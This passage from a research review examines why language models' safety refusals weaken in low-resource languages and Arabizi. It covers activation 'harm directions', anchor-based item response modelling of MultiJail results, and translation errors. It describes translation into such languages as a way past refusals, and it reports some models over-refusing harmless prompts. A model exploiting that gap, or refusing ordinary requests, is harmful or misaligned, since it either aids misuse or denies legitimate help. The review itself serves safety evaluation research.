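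For such models, safety training could matter more than reading practice. Zbib and colleagues trained five models on a mixture of refusals and helpful answers in standard Arabic, with no Arabizi. All five then refused more harmful Arabizi requests, by about 5 to 13 percentage points. Fanar's refusal rate rose from 43.8% to 53.3%, while its refusal of harmless Arabizi requests stayed around 3%. Training in standard Arabic is unlikely to have taught Fanar to read Arabizi, so it could probably already read some of the harmful requests it had earlier failed to refuse.

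## Internal activations: harm recognised but not refused

The models Bin Safi tested could often pick out the meaning of a respelled request that they had failed to refuse. Researchers can look for a similar mismatch without questioning the model by examining its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. Aziz and colleagues did this for three open models and concluded that the models usually detect the harm in a request written in a low-resource language but don't act on it. They have good evidence that harmful prompts leave a trace in the activations, but that trace doesn't show that the models understood the request.

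### A direction for harm

Aziz and colleagues sorted their 23 languages by share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The six low-resource languages, each with less than 0.1%, were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Every language had the same 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts, machine-translated from English. Refusal of harmful prompts averaged 78.9% in medium-resource languages, between the 87.9% of high-resource and the 43.9% of low-resource ones. Gemma's refusals held up much better than the others':

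| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.6% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 32.5% | 5.9% |

The judge had instructions to count garbled and irrelevant answers as non-refusals, so these rates don't show how often the models helped.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every word fragment. Aziz and colleagues took the list for the last fragment of each prompt, at one middle layer. They averaged these lists over harmful prompts (μ_H) and over harmless prompts (μ_N) in the ten high-resource languages. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is the harmfulness direction *v*. The projection score *s* of a prompt measures how far its own list, *h*, lies along that direction:

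v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

s = h · v

Suppose each list has only two numbers, the harmful average is (4, 3), and the harmless average is (1, −1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so *v* = (0.6, 0.8). A prompt with activations (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. The average harmful prompt scores 4.8, and the average harmless prompt scores −0.2.

Aziz and colleagues used the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well the score separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if two harmful prompts score 3 and 5 and two harmless ones score 1 and 4, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.75.

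The direction separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource languages, although it was computed without any prompts in those languages. Most AUCs were above 0.85, and even the lowest were far above chance. These figures rely on the benchmark's own labels, so the judge's errors don't affect them. Aziz and colleagues also found that intervening on the direction changes how often the models refuse, so it has some causal influence on refusal.

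### How separation can survive when refusal fails

Harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages. A smoke alarm can fail in a similar way. If dust on the sensor lowers its readings, smoky air may still read higher than clean air, but too low to set off the alarm.

Suppose a model refuses any prompt that scores above 1.8, and that the scores of each kind of prompt follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1:

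| | English | L: harmful scores lower | L: all scores lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harmless score | 0 | 0 | −1.35 |
| Average harmful score | 3 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Harmful prompts refused | 88% | 44% | 44% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 3.6% | 3.6% | 0.1% |

The refusal rate halves in both versions of L, but the AUC falls only slightly in one and stays the same in the other. This can happen because refusal depends on how many scores pass a fixed threshold, whereas AUC depends on the order of the scores.

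A downward shift can't be the whole explanation, though, because it should reduce refusals of harmless prompts or leave them unchanged. Instead, they rose from about 1% in high-resource languages to 9.8% in low-resource ones. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, refusal rates of 43.9% for harmful prompts and 9.8% for harmless ones correspond to an AUC of about 0.79, so the models' refusals seem to separate the two kinds of prompt somewhat less well than their activations do.

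The mismatch is clearest for Qwen in Amharic, where it refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones. Its refusals did not distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, even though its activations did. In Yoruba it refused 43.5% of harmful prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones, which looks more like blind refusal or general overcaution than a threshold set too high.

Aziz and colleagues also built a repair that strengthens refusal when a classifier reading the activations flags a prompt as harmful. Using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language, it raised refusal of harmful prompts from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless prompts rose only to 12.7%. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 93.7% of the harmful prompts that the model still did not refuse. In Qwen, it had missed only 32.2%, so most of Qwen's remaining failures happened after the classifier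 had flagged the prompt.

Some of those failures may come from trouble producing legible text. Oppong and colleagues had native speakers review answers from the same Qwen model and reported severe corruption of the Amharic script. A refusal that comes out as meaningless characters counts as a non-refusal, even if the model's activations clearly mark the request as harmful.

### Weaker separation as the explanation

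An earlier paper, *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), compared activations for harmful and harmless prompts in 14 languages. The differences between the two groups pointed in roughly the same direction in each language, but the groups were less distinct outside English. Wang and colleagues concluded that this "insufficient separation" weakens the signal to refuse. Aziz and colleagues describe the account as one of weaker semantic understanding. That is a stronger claim than Wang and colleagues make, because a model could understand two requests well and still represent them in similar ways.

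Wang and colleagues measured separation with the silhouette score. For each prompt, let *a* be its average distance to prompts of its own kind and *b* its average distance to prompts of the other kind. The score is (b − a) / max(a, b), averaged over all prompts, so a higher value means more distinct groups. Their results for Llama 3.1 8B don't fit the account well:

| Language | Silhouette score | Harmful prompts not refused |
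|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9% |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9% |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5% |

Llama separated harmful from harmless prompts better in Yoruba than in German, as measured by silhouette score, but refused far fewer of the Yoruba prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba score to harmful prompts that lie close together without being well separated from the harmless ones. They may be right, but then the silhouette score is a poor measure of that separation.

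*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) does find the expected pattern in a larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. In English, the silhouette score was 0.356 and the model failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful prompts. The corresponding figures were 0.169 and 24.7% in Belarusian, 0.065 and 92.0% in Tajik, and 0.046 and 87.9% in Bashkir.

These scores all come from layer 30, which Ivanova chose because it worked for English. When she compared the languages at every layer, the Bashkir signal was most similar to the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal at around layers 20 to 25. A weak signal at one layer may therefore mean that the researcher measured the wrong layer.

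### Failures of detection and failures of action

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tried to sort languages by where refusal breaks down. An *upstream* failure means the model's representation of harm is too weak to trigger refusal. A *downstream* failure means the representation is adequate but something suppresses the refusal. In a *mixed* failure, both signals are weak.

The study tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B in 18 languages. Its main improvement on earlier work is a matched harmless prompt for each of 385 harmful ones. Each harmless prompt replaces only the harmful phrase and keeps the sentence structure and length, so a classifier can't tell the two sets apart by format alone.

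Classifiers trained on the activations reached an AUC of at least 0.85 in the better-resourced languages and in a middle group including Hindi and Swahili. In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC approached chance in the later layers of all three models. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the middle group mostly shows "subthreshold activation", where a usable signal of harm is present but too weak to produce a refusal, and that the signal can collapse in the languages with the fewest resources.

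*Minionese* labels most cases as mixed, a few low-resource ones as upstream, and none as downstream, the category closest to a pure failure of action. Aziz and colleagues, by contrast, describe such cases as failures of action and not of representation. The two studies agree more on the measurements than on the labels, since both find a signal of harm that is often present but weak.

They do disagree about Yoruba, where Aziz and colleagues found AUCs well above chance in the same Llama and Qwen models. This may be because Aziz and colleagues used middle layers. It may also be because they did not match their harmful and harmless prompts, which could have made the two sets easier to tell apart.

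*Minionese* also counts any coherent non-refusal as a successful attack. A program checks an answer's language, length and characters, but not whether it is relevant to the request. By this measure, attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded for 100% of Yoruba prompts. In Anyanwu and colleagues' test, only 8% of the same model's Yoruba answers showed understanding, so most of the answers *Minionese* counted as successes are probably deflections. A signal that fails to trigger refusal in such cases doesn't mean the model chose to help.

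### A faint English signal in four African languages

Oppong and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili with their dataset, LoDNA. They computed the difference between average harmful and harmless activations in English (r_E) and in each African language (r_L), and then measured how much of the English difference survived:

retained = 100% × (r_E · r_L) / (r_E · r_E)

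If r_E is (3, 4) and r_L is (1, 0), the retained share is 3/25, or 12%. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the share was often negative, and it was below 10% in every case except Llama in Swahili, where it was about 27%.

The retained share can be low even when the AUC is high. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts score 10 points apart on average in English but only 1 point apart in L, so L retains 10% of the gap. If scores within each group in L have a standard deviation of 0.3, the AUC is 0.99. The share is low because it measures the gap in L relative to the gap in English, whereas the AUC depends on the size of the gap relative to the spread of scores within L.

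The negative shares are harder to reconcile with Aziz and colleagues' results. For Llama in Amharic the share was −7.4%, so harmless prompts scored *higher* on average than harmful ones. The choice of harmless prompts is a likely reason. In LoDNA they come from a different source for English than for the African languages, and the Twi ones come from a collection of translated text. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts in Twi therefore also reflects differences in subject and style, which may not match those in the English data.

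The same problem affects another LoDNA result. Native speakers rewrote the literal translations to suit local culture, and the harm directions from the two versions were almost identical, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996 (1 means the same direction). Oppong and colleagues take this as evidence that the models encode the concepts without connecting them to refusal. But both directions are calculated by subtracting the same average for harmless prompts. If those prompts are very different from the harmful ones, the two directions will be similar even if the model understands neither version.

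They also cite a Swahili answer from Mistral as a case where the model clearly understood a harmful request and complied. But the reviewer of that example noted that the model had only "limited understanding" of one version of the request and no understanding of the other.

### What a harm score might be picking up

A classifier can find patterns in a model's activations that do not affect the model's answers. This objection is weaker against Aziz and colleagues than against *Minionese*, which describes its evidence as correlational. Aziz and colleagues took their direction from other languages, so they did not fit it to patterns in Amharic or Yoruba, and they showed that intervening on it can influence refusal. But the direction may still play little part when the model answers an Amharic prompt without intervention.

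It is also uncertain what the direction represents. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that models have distinct directions for judging a request harmful and for refusing it, and that researchers often treat the refusal direction as a measure of harm. Aziz and colleagues chose the layer at which their direction had the most effect on refusal, so their harmfulness score may partly measure an inclination to refuse. If it does, a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model judged the request less harmful.

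A prompt's subject may also explain much of the separation. Aziz and colleagues took their harmful prompts from sets such as AdvBench and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. A model could tell many of them apart by recognising a single word for a weapon. Suppose it recognises such a word in 75% of harmful prompts and in no harmless ones, and gives all the other prompts the same score. The AUC would then be 0.75 + 0.25/2 = 0.875, even though the model had not understood any complete request.

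*Minionese* controls for sentence structure, but the swapped phrase still contains the alarming words. A better test would use harmless requests that contain the same words as the harmful ones. Akinode and colleagues suspect that models react to alarming words, because the models they tested often refused close to half of the harmless prompts on similar topics.

Aziz and colleagues found similar evidence when they tested their classifiers on new prompts from IndoSafety, a benchmark in Indonesian and related regional languages whose harmful prompts were written or edited by native speakers. The best versions reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts) of about 90% for Qwen and Gemma and 71% for Llama. The classifiers did worst on privacy leaks, misleading information and overreliance on chatbots, where Aziz and colleagues note that the wording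 is less direct than in requests about weapons or crime. The harmless prompts still came from Alpaca, so they still differed in subject from the harmful ones.

Even a model that does recognise a request as harmful may not understand it well enough for a safety test. It might register that a Swahili request concerns something dangerous without knowing whether the user wants instructions, a news summary or a warning. The small models that Nawal and colleagues tested, including Llama 3.1 8B, could state the goal of only 44% of harmful Swahili requests. An AUC therefore can't replace *c*, the share of requests that a model understands.

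### Competence or propensity?

Suppose a model refuses every prompt scoring above 1.8, whatever the language, and refuses fewer harmful prompts in L because they score lower than their English originals. If willingness to refuse means the rule the model applies, it hasn't changed, and the weaker signal reaching that rule is a loss of competence. If willingness means how often the model refuses requests it understands, it has fallen, provided the model understood the requests in L.

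This report uses the second definition of propensity, so the answer depends on why the scores dropped. A model might fully understand an Amharic request but score it lower because its safety training included little Amharic, which is a difference in propensity. The lower score could also come from understanding only half the words, which is a difference in competence. Both would look the same in the projection scores.

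A model may fail to refuse a harmful request without having used the meaning that can be recovered from its activations. That failure belongs under propensity if recoverable meaning is enough to count as understanding, but at least partly under competence if the model must also have used that meaning.

The repair's success doesn't settle the question. It used only 64 labelled examples per language, far too few to teach a model Amharic, so the models must already have contained useful information about harm. But that information could have come from a few familiar words.

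A more direct test would also check whether the same model understands the same prompts. If requests that the model explains correctly still score well below their English originals, misreading alone doesn't explain the shift. If only the misread requests score lower, poor comprehension is the likelier cause. Aziz and colleagues, Ifebi and colleagues, and Oppong and colleagues all measured activations without this check.

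## MultiJail in ten languages: an item response model of refusal

Companies rarely release the weights of their leading commercial models, so outside researchers usually can't read the activations and have to work from the answers. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang and colleagues collected 1.9 million answers and fitted an item response model that splits the chance of a safe answer into effects of the model, the prompt and the language. The item response model handles uneven translation better than a refusal rate does, but it doesn't measure comprehension, even though the name of one of its parameters suggests it does.

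### 61 configurations, 315 prompts

Zhang and colleagues used the 315 MultiJail prompts in English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek through the companies' paid interfaces. They ran each model at two to four sampling settings, which control how random an answer's wording is, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language.

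The analysis leaves out answers that the judge, GPT-5.2, scored 0 as irrelevant, incoherent or missing, so the safe rate is close to the adjusted refusal rate, but only 0.7% of the data is missing. The judge also marked replies as safe when they offered only general information nobody could act on, so a safe answer is not necessarily a flat refusal.

The 61 configurations provide little more information than 16 models would. Settings of the same model differed by 0.04 on the latent trait, compared with 0.47 between different models with almost the same attack success rate. Repeating the analysis with one setting per model barely changed the ranking (a correlation of 0.993), so the results don't depend on counting each model several times. But 16 models are still a small sample for comparing prompts, however many answers each model gives.

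Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the English versions of the 315 prompts, and it classified 45 as benign or mostly benign, including one that asks how to protect a credit card from criminals. Refusing to answer these prompts still counts as safe, so the trait is partly the "refusal strictness" that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found in other benchmarks.

### Six parameters

The probability that model *j* gives a safe answer to prompt *i* in language L is

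P(safe) = σ(α_i[(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

| Parameter | Belongs to | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The model | Its general inclination to answer safely |
| δ | The model in language L | How far that inclination differs in L |
| α | The prompt | Discrimination, the same in every language |
| β | The prompt | Difficulty in English (higher means fewer safe answers) |
| γ | Language L | A change in difficulty that all prompts share |
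| τ | The prompt in language L | A further change for this prompt only |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there.

For a prompt with α = 2 and β = 0.3 and a model with θ = 1.3, the probability of a safe answer in English is σ(2 × (1.3 − 0.3)) = σ(2), or 88%. If the model has δ = −0.2 in L, the language has γ = 0.3 and the prompt has τ = 0.5, the model's trait falls to 1.1 and the prompt's difficulty rises to 1.1. The probability is then σ(0), or 50%. With τ = 0, it would have been σ(1), or 73%. The general effects of the language, δ and γ, therefore account for the drop from 88% to 73%, and the effect particular to this prompt in L, τ, accounts for the further drop to 50%.

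Exam boards would call τ, but not γ, differential item functioning (DIF). Stewart and colleagues make the same distinction when they compare AI developers on an English benchmark. One developer's models may be safer overall even if no item is faulty.

### Finding 40 anchors

Adding 0.2 to γ for one language and subtracting 0.2 from every τ in that language would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Translated exams have the same problem of fixing the scale, and the remedy in both cases is to use anchor items. Here, the anchor items are prompts whose τ the researchers assume to be about zero.

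Zhang and colleagues first tried purification, which repeatedly removes prompts with DIF from the anchor set. It removed every prompt, because a prompt had to function the same way in all ten languages to stay. This is unsurprising if DIF is as common in safety prompts as in maths questions, where Dhar and colleagues found it in 48.3% of the tested items for the average language. If half of the prompts shifted in each of nine languages independently, only one in 512 would be stable in all nine, and MultiJail has 315 prompts.

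This attempt used only prompts with a safe rate between 5% and 95%. When Zhang and colleagues dropped that filter, purification did find anchors, but they covered such a narrow range of difficulty that γ and the average τ had an absolute correlation of 0.94. The fit could therefore barely separate the effect of a hard language from the effect of a collection of hard prompts.

They eventually used their own method, calculating Lord's chi-square for each prompt in each language, averaging it over the languages, and taking the 40 prompts with the lowest averages as anchors. As they acknowledge, a prompt can have a low average even if it is stable in most languages but not in one, and they didn't test how the results change with a different number of anchors.

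They then checked the anchors with logistic regression, which needs no common scale. The two methods' rankings of the prompts correlated at 0.36. The median chi-square for DIF was much lower for the anchors than for the other candidates (20.0 against 51.8), but the median effect sizes were close (0.056 against 0.063). Zhang and colleagues call the anchors "comparatively, though not perfectly, invariant", which seems fair.

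Mantel–Haenszel worked poorly on these data because it needs both safe and unsafe answers from each language in enough of its score bands. With about 90% of answers safe and large differences between languages, many bands were empty or nearly empty. About 32% of the combinations of prompt and language gave no result. Most of the others fell into the worst of ETS's three categories, whose thresholds suit the small effects found in exams. The method even made the anchors look worse than the other prompts, with a median absolute delta of 3.94 against 2.94. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the method's instability and used Mantel–Haenszel only to check the rough order of the prompts.

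### Soft anchors and the horseshoe prior

The fit is Bayesian, so each parameter has a prior, a distribution describing which values are plausible before seeing the data. The anchors are soft, meaning that their τ may differ from zero, but the prior makes all but tiny differences unlikely. A software version of the model, AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.models.multifacet_twopl* (2026), puts half of an anchor's prior probability within 0.01 of zero.

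For the other 275 prompts, Zhang and colleagues gave τ a horseshoe prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. It shrinks small values of τ towards zero, since they are probably noise, and barely changes large ones. An ordinary bell-shaped prior would shrink the large values too, and γ could then include some of the effects of a few unusual prompts.

With the horseshoe prior, γ and the average τ had a correlation of 0.08 across languages, compared with −0.19 under a bell-shaped prior. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the horseshoe prior separates the two better. The evidence is weak, because nine languages are too few to distinguish between correlations this small. The correlation would also stay the same if every language's γ were off by the same amount.

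The horseshoe prior also assumes that most prompts hardly change between languages. Dhar and colleagues' maths results make this doubtful, at least for Swahili, where more than 60% of the tested questions shifted.

### When the shifts point one way

To see how well their anchor selection works, Zhang and colleagues simulated answers from tests of the same size as the real one, in which they knew which prompts had DIF. They varied the share of such prompts from 10% to 50% and ran each condition 300 times. In one version, equal numbers of prompts became harder and easier. In another, all the affected prompts became harder by 0.46, the median size of τ in the real data. In a third, they drew the sizes and directions of the shifts from the real estimates, of which 59% were positive. The table gives the share of the 40 anchors that had DIF:

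| Prompts with DIF | Random choice of anchors | Balanced shifts | Shifts drawn from the estimates | All shifts harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 25% | 0.9% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 40% | 2.4% | 17.3% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 4.2% | 27.0% | 60.4% |

The method does very well if the shifts are balanced, but if half of the prompts have become harder, it does worse than choosing anchors at random.

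Zhang and colleagues modelled their simulations on those in *Anchor Selection Strategies for DIF Analysis* (Kopf, Zeileis and Strobl, 2015), which cites earlier doubts that balanced DIF is common in practice. Poor comprehension is a good reason to share those doubts, because if a model reads a language badly, most of the affected prompts should shift in the same direction.

Other methods fail in the same way. In *Anchor Point Selection*, Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021) simulated tests in which 60% of the items had shifted by the same amount, and most methods identified the shifted majority as the unaffected items. They argue that both readings are equally valid, since each group of items is internally consistent, and that there is no way to tell from real data which one is right. Suppose 60% of MultiJail's prompts became harder by 0.5 in Swahili and the rest stayed the same. A method that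 treats the majority as unaffected would estimate that Swahili is harder by 0.5 in general and that the other 40% of prompts are unusually easy in it.

*DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* shows that a method that minimizes total DIF avoids this mistake if all items discriminate equally and more than half have no DIF. Nobody knows whether MultiJail meets those conditions in Swahili or Javanese.

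In the simulation with shifts drawn from the real estimates, the anchor selection always beats random choice. But those estimates depend on the anchors whose quality is in question, and Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a consistency check, not independent validation. They also point out that many of the resampled shifts are close to zero, so some contaminated anchors would do little harm. Even so, 27% contamination is about 11 anchors out of 40, and the simulation does not test DIF rates above 50%.

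### English as the least safe language

English had the highest attack success rate overall here, although most studies find that models are safest in English. Of the 61 configurations, 22 were less safe in English than in any of the other nine languages. Counting each model once gives a similar result (six of 16), as does replacing English with another language as the reference (19 to 22 of 61).

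The pattern is strong in xAI's Grok models. In the versions that answer without a reasoning step, 35.4% of answers in English and 18.8% of answers in Bengali were unsafe. The reasoning versions gave far fewer unsafe answers, but still more in English (10.0%) than in Bengali (6.8%).

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the prompts may be the reason, since their writers worded them to get past safeguards in English, and that wording may lose some of its effect in translation. They also argue that translation can't fully explain the reversal, because all the models received the same prompts and only some developers' models showed it. That argument seems sound, but it doesn't identify what else contributes. Developers' safety training or their models' ability in Bengali could each produce a difference between developers.

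This finding is visible in the plain rates, so it doesn't depend on the item response model. The model matters more for ranking the configurations. In the overall ranking, 43% of them move by ten places or more when ranked by the model instead of by attack success rate. Within a single language, the two rankings agree closely.

### Translation errors and one question about a car

Zhang and colleagues compared τ with the quality of each translation. Four automatic measures of quality had correlations of around −0.10 with τ, so translation quality explains about 1% of the variation in τ. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali also rated 945 pairs of prompts, and their ratings had a correlation of −0.01 with τ.

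Correlations can be this small even when some translations contain serious errors. The native speakers rated 40 of the 945 translations (4%) poor or unintelligible. Those translations had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for good ones. Because there were so few of them, they can explain only about 1% of the overall variation, even though the difference matters a lot for those prompts.

Among prompts with very high τ, the native speakers found six severe mistranslations, four in Bengali and two in Chinese. In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it. In Bengali, a question about selling drugs used a word for medicine, and one about stealing a car became one about warming it up. No native speakers checked the translations into six of the languages, so MultiJail probably has more errors of this kind.

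But mistranslation doesn't fully explain even the worst case. The car question has the highest τ in the benchmark, 8.56 in Swahili, and the mistranslated Bengali version has 8.20. The Thai version, which isn't among the severe mistranslations, has 7.92, and τ is also above 5 in Javanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Italian. Since the prompt is an outlier in so many languages, it's more likely that the English version is unusual. Perhaps models have learned to refuse that exact English phrase.

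This may be a wider problem, because τ measures every translation against English. When Zhang and colleagues looked for patterns in τ across prompts, the main pattern they found was a gap of similar size in all nine languages. When they used other languages as the reference, the lists of the 100 most extreme prompts had about 55 prompts in common on average. That is far more than expected by chance, but a large part of each list still depends on the reference.

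The car question also distorts a finding about types of harm. Among the 100 highest values of τ, theft has the highest average (4.02), and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gaps tend to cluster in physical harms such as theft and weapons. But at least eight of the 18 theft entries are the car question in different languages. Without those eight, the average for theft falls to about 2.1, slightly below the average for discrimination (2.17). The average for weapons stays at 2.70.

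A large τ doesn't necessarily mean a large change in behaviour, because the formula multiplies it by the prompt's discrimination, α. A fall in a prompt's safe rate from 98% in English to 43% in L corresponds to a τ of 1.5 if α is 2.72, the average, but 8.3 if α is 0.5. Ranking prompts by τ therefore tends to place those that discriminate poorly higher.

Differences in culture seem to explain some of the remaining cases. Native speakers looked at 30 prompts with a perfect translation and an extreme τ, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some refer to American institutions, such as the FBI or Social Security numbers, and five seemed less threatening, less specific or different in tone in the other language. The native speakers didn't check prompts with an ordinary τ for such mismatches, so it is hard to say whether 12 out of 30 is a lot.

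Judging errors also contribute. On the 100 most extreme prompt-language pairs, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with a kappa of only 0.45, against 0.76 on the rest. Native speakers checked GPT-5.2's labels in just three languages. For the others, the human evaluators read Google's translations of the answers.

Zhang and colleagues repeated parts of the analysis on XSafety, another multilingual benchmark written mostly in English. Translation quality again had almost no relation to τ (−0.02) and a somewhat stronger relation to the safe rate (0.22).

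### Good predictions from any split

The fitted model predicts answers well. Zhang and colleagues held out parts of the data in three ways and used the AUC to measure how well the predictions separated safe answers from unsafe ones:

| Predictor | Random fifth held out | One language held out | One developer held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.939 | 0.875 | 0.834 |
| Model without τ | 0.887 | 0.875 | 0.807 |
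| Average safe rate of each prompt in each language | 0.894 | 0.500 | 0.863 |
| Average safe rate of each test-taker | 0.701 | 0.701 | 0.500 |

τ clearly improves predictions in the first column, so prompts do behave differently across languages. It can't help with a language left out of the fit, where the model relies on its estimates for the test-takers and the English prompts. The simple predictors in that column are rather easy to beat, because none of them used a prompt's average safe rate in the other languages. When a whole developer is left out, a simple table of averages predicts better than the full model.

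These scores show that the formula describes the answers, but not that it correctly separates the model's effect from the language's, because very different ways of separating them give identical predictions. The stability of the estimates doesn't show this either. Estimates from two halves of the data correlated at 0.995 for θ and 0.904 for τ, but both sets relied on the same assumptions.

### How the priors divide γ from δ

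*DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* notes that an ordinary comparison of two groups leaves only one constant undetermined, and that a single sound anchor can determine it. Zhang and colleagues' formula has a second such constant. Adding the same number to γ and to every model's δ in a language doesn't change the formula's result, because it subtracts one from the other. Anchors can't determine this second constant, since the shift affects them in the same way as every other prompt.

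In the worked example, these three accounts all give a 50% chance of a safe answer:

| Account of language L | γ | δ |
|---|---|---|
| The language is harder and the model is unchanged | 0.5 | 0 |
| Some of each | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| The language is no harder and the model is less safe in it | 0 | −0.5 |

The data can show that one model lost more than another in L. They can't show how much of the average loss belongs to the language and how much to the models, so the priors decide. If γ has a prior with standard deviation *s*_γ, each δ has one with standard deviation *s*_δ, both centred on zero, and there are *N* configurations, the most probable split gives γ this share of the common shift:

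s_γ² / (s_γ² + s_δ²/N)

AIMS Foundations' code sets *s*_γ to 1 and *s*_δ to 0.5. With 61 configurations, γ gets 99.6% of the shift. If *s*_γ were 0.05, γ would get 38%, and every prediction would stay the same. Treating a shift shared by all the models as a property of the language is therefore a reasonable convention rather than a finding about the language.

The published estimates don't quite follow the rule. In the simulation's inputs, δ averages −0.26 outside English, whereas these priors would bring it very close to zero. The published fit may have used other priors or constraints. The difference isn't trivial, because γ only reaches about 0.7 in size, and moving the average of δ into γ would raise γ by 0.26 on average without changing any prediction.

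### What "processing difficulty" measures

γ is the part of the change in safety that all prompts and models share. Zhang and colleagues call it "global language processing difficulty", but they estimate it only from whether answers were safe, with no measure of how well models read each language. Weaker safety training in Swahili at every company would also raise γ. AIMS Foundations' code uses a more neutral name for the same parameter, "global facet shift".

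The estimates of γ don't fit its name. Zhang and colleagues count a prompt as harder than in English when its τ exceeds the absolute value of γ, which is correct only if γ is negative. The raw rates also suggest that γ is negative, since English was the least safe language overall. If γ measured processing difficulty, Javanese would be easier than English for these models to process.

Trouble with reading could make γ negative because of how the judge scored the answers. A model that misreads a harmful request will seldom produce specific harmful help by accident. Its answer either gets a 0 and drops out, or looks like a refusal or a harmless generality and counts as safe. So a negative γ could mean that models are less willing to help outside English, or that they understand less and some of their misreadings are scored as safe.

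Comprehension may affect the other parameters too. A model that is especially poor at Bengali would have an unusual δ, and so would one with unusual safety training in Bengali. A prompt with a word that few models know would have an unusual τ.

The formula gives each prompt a single discrimination for all languages, so it can't represent a flatter slope in L, which is one possible sign of poor comprehension. Zhang and colleagues' logistic regressions cast doubt on the assumption of equal slopes, since they detected a change in slope in an average of three of the nine languages for each anchor and 5.6 for each of the other candidates. Some of this change probably ends up in δ and τ.

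The answers were also less consistent in the low-resource languages, where the same configuration more often refused a prompt on some of its ten attempts and complied on others. This would fit patchy comprehension and weak safety training equally well.

### The audit of Grok's answers

Zhang and colleagues anticipated the objection that the reversal might come from misunderstanding. They had GPT-4.1 mini look through the Grok models' answers in four languages for signs that the model couldn't understand the language, and then recalculated the unsafe rates without those answers. The last column is a further calculation. It gives the share of requests that would have to fail harmlessly, and pass as safe, to explain the lower unsafe rate if Grok were exactly as willing as in English:

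| Language | Not understood, according to the audit | Unsafe, before → after correction | Failures needed to explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 22.0% → 22.3% | – |
| Bengali | 0.7% | 12.3% → 12.5% | 44% |
| Swahili | 1.8% | 14.7% → 15.0% | 33% |
| Javanese | 4.0% | 15.4% → 16.1% | 28% |

The average for the three low-resource languages is 2.2%, and the correction changes every rate by less than one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the reversal is real.

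The audit would miss most misunderstandings, however. Its instructions count every refusal of a harmful request, and any answer that engages with the content at all, as a sign that the model understood. Bin Safi criticised the same circular step in measures of engagement. A refusal in Javanese passes as understood even if the model didn't understand the prompt, and so does an answer to a slightly different question. The audit mainly finds replies stating that the model can't read the prompt, requests for a translation, and replies in an unrelated language. It also labelled 0.6% of the English answers as not understood, so some of the few misunderstandings it reports are probably false alarms.

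Still, the gap seems too large for misunderstanding to explain all of it. Grok would have had to misread a third of the Swahili requests or answer them too vaguely to do harm. The closed models that Nawal and colleagues tested could state the goal of about 91% of harmful Swahili requests. Grok wasn't among them, and the requests were different, but a failure rate several times higher would be surprising in a model of the same generation. So Grok is probably less willing to give harmful help in Swahili than in English, at least on these prompts. This conclusion relies on comprehension measured in another study, not on any of the six parameters.

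Testing comprehension of the 315 prompts directly would make the case much stronger. It would also provide the data needed to add a separate term for comprehension to the formula, since safety labels don't contain that data.

All 16 models are commercial, which Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation because they couldn't examine activations. The models read the ten languages fairly well, so the lack of a comprehension parameter matters less here than it would elsewhere. The small open models in Nawal and colleagues' study could state the goal of only 10% of Igbo requests. If the same formula were fitted to their answers, θ, δ and γ would mostly describe how the models respond to text they can't read.

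## Models with separate parameters for comprehension and willingness

A formula that distinguishes comprehension from willingness, as Zhang and colleagues' does not, needs separate parameters and data for each. AI researchers have built parts of such a formula, and psychometricians have complete versions for people who skip exam questions.

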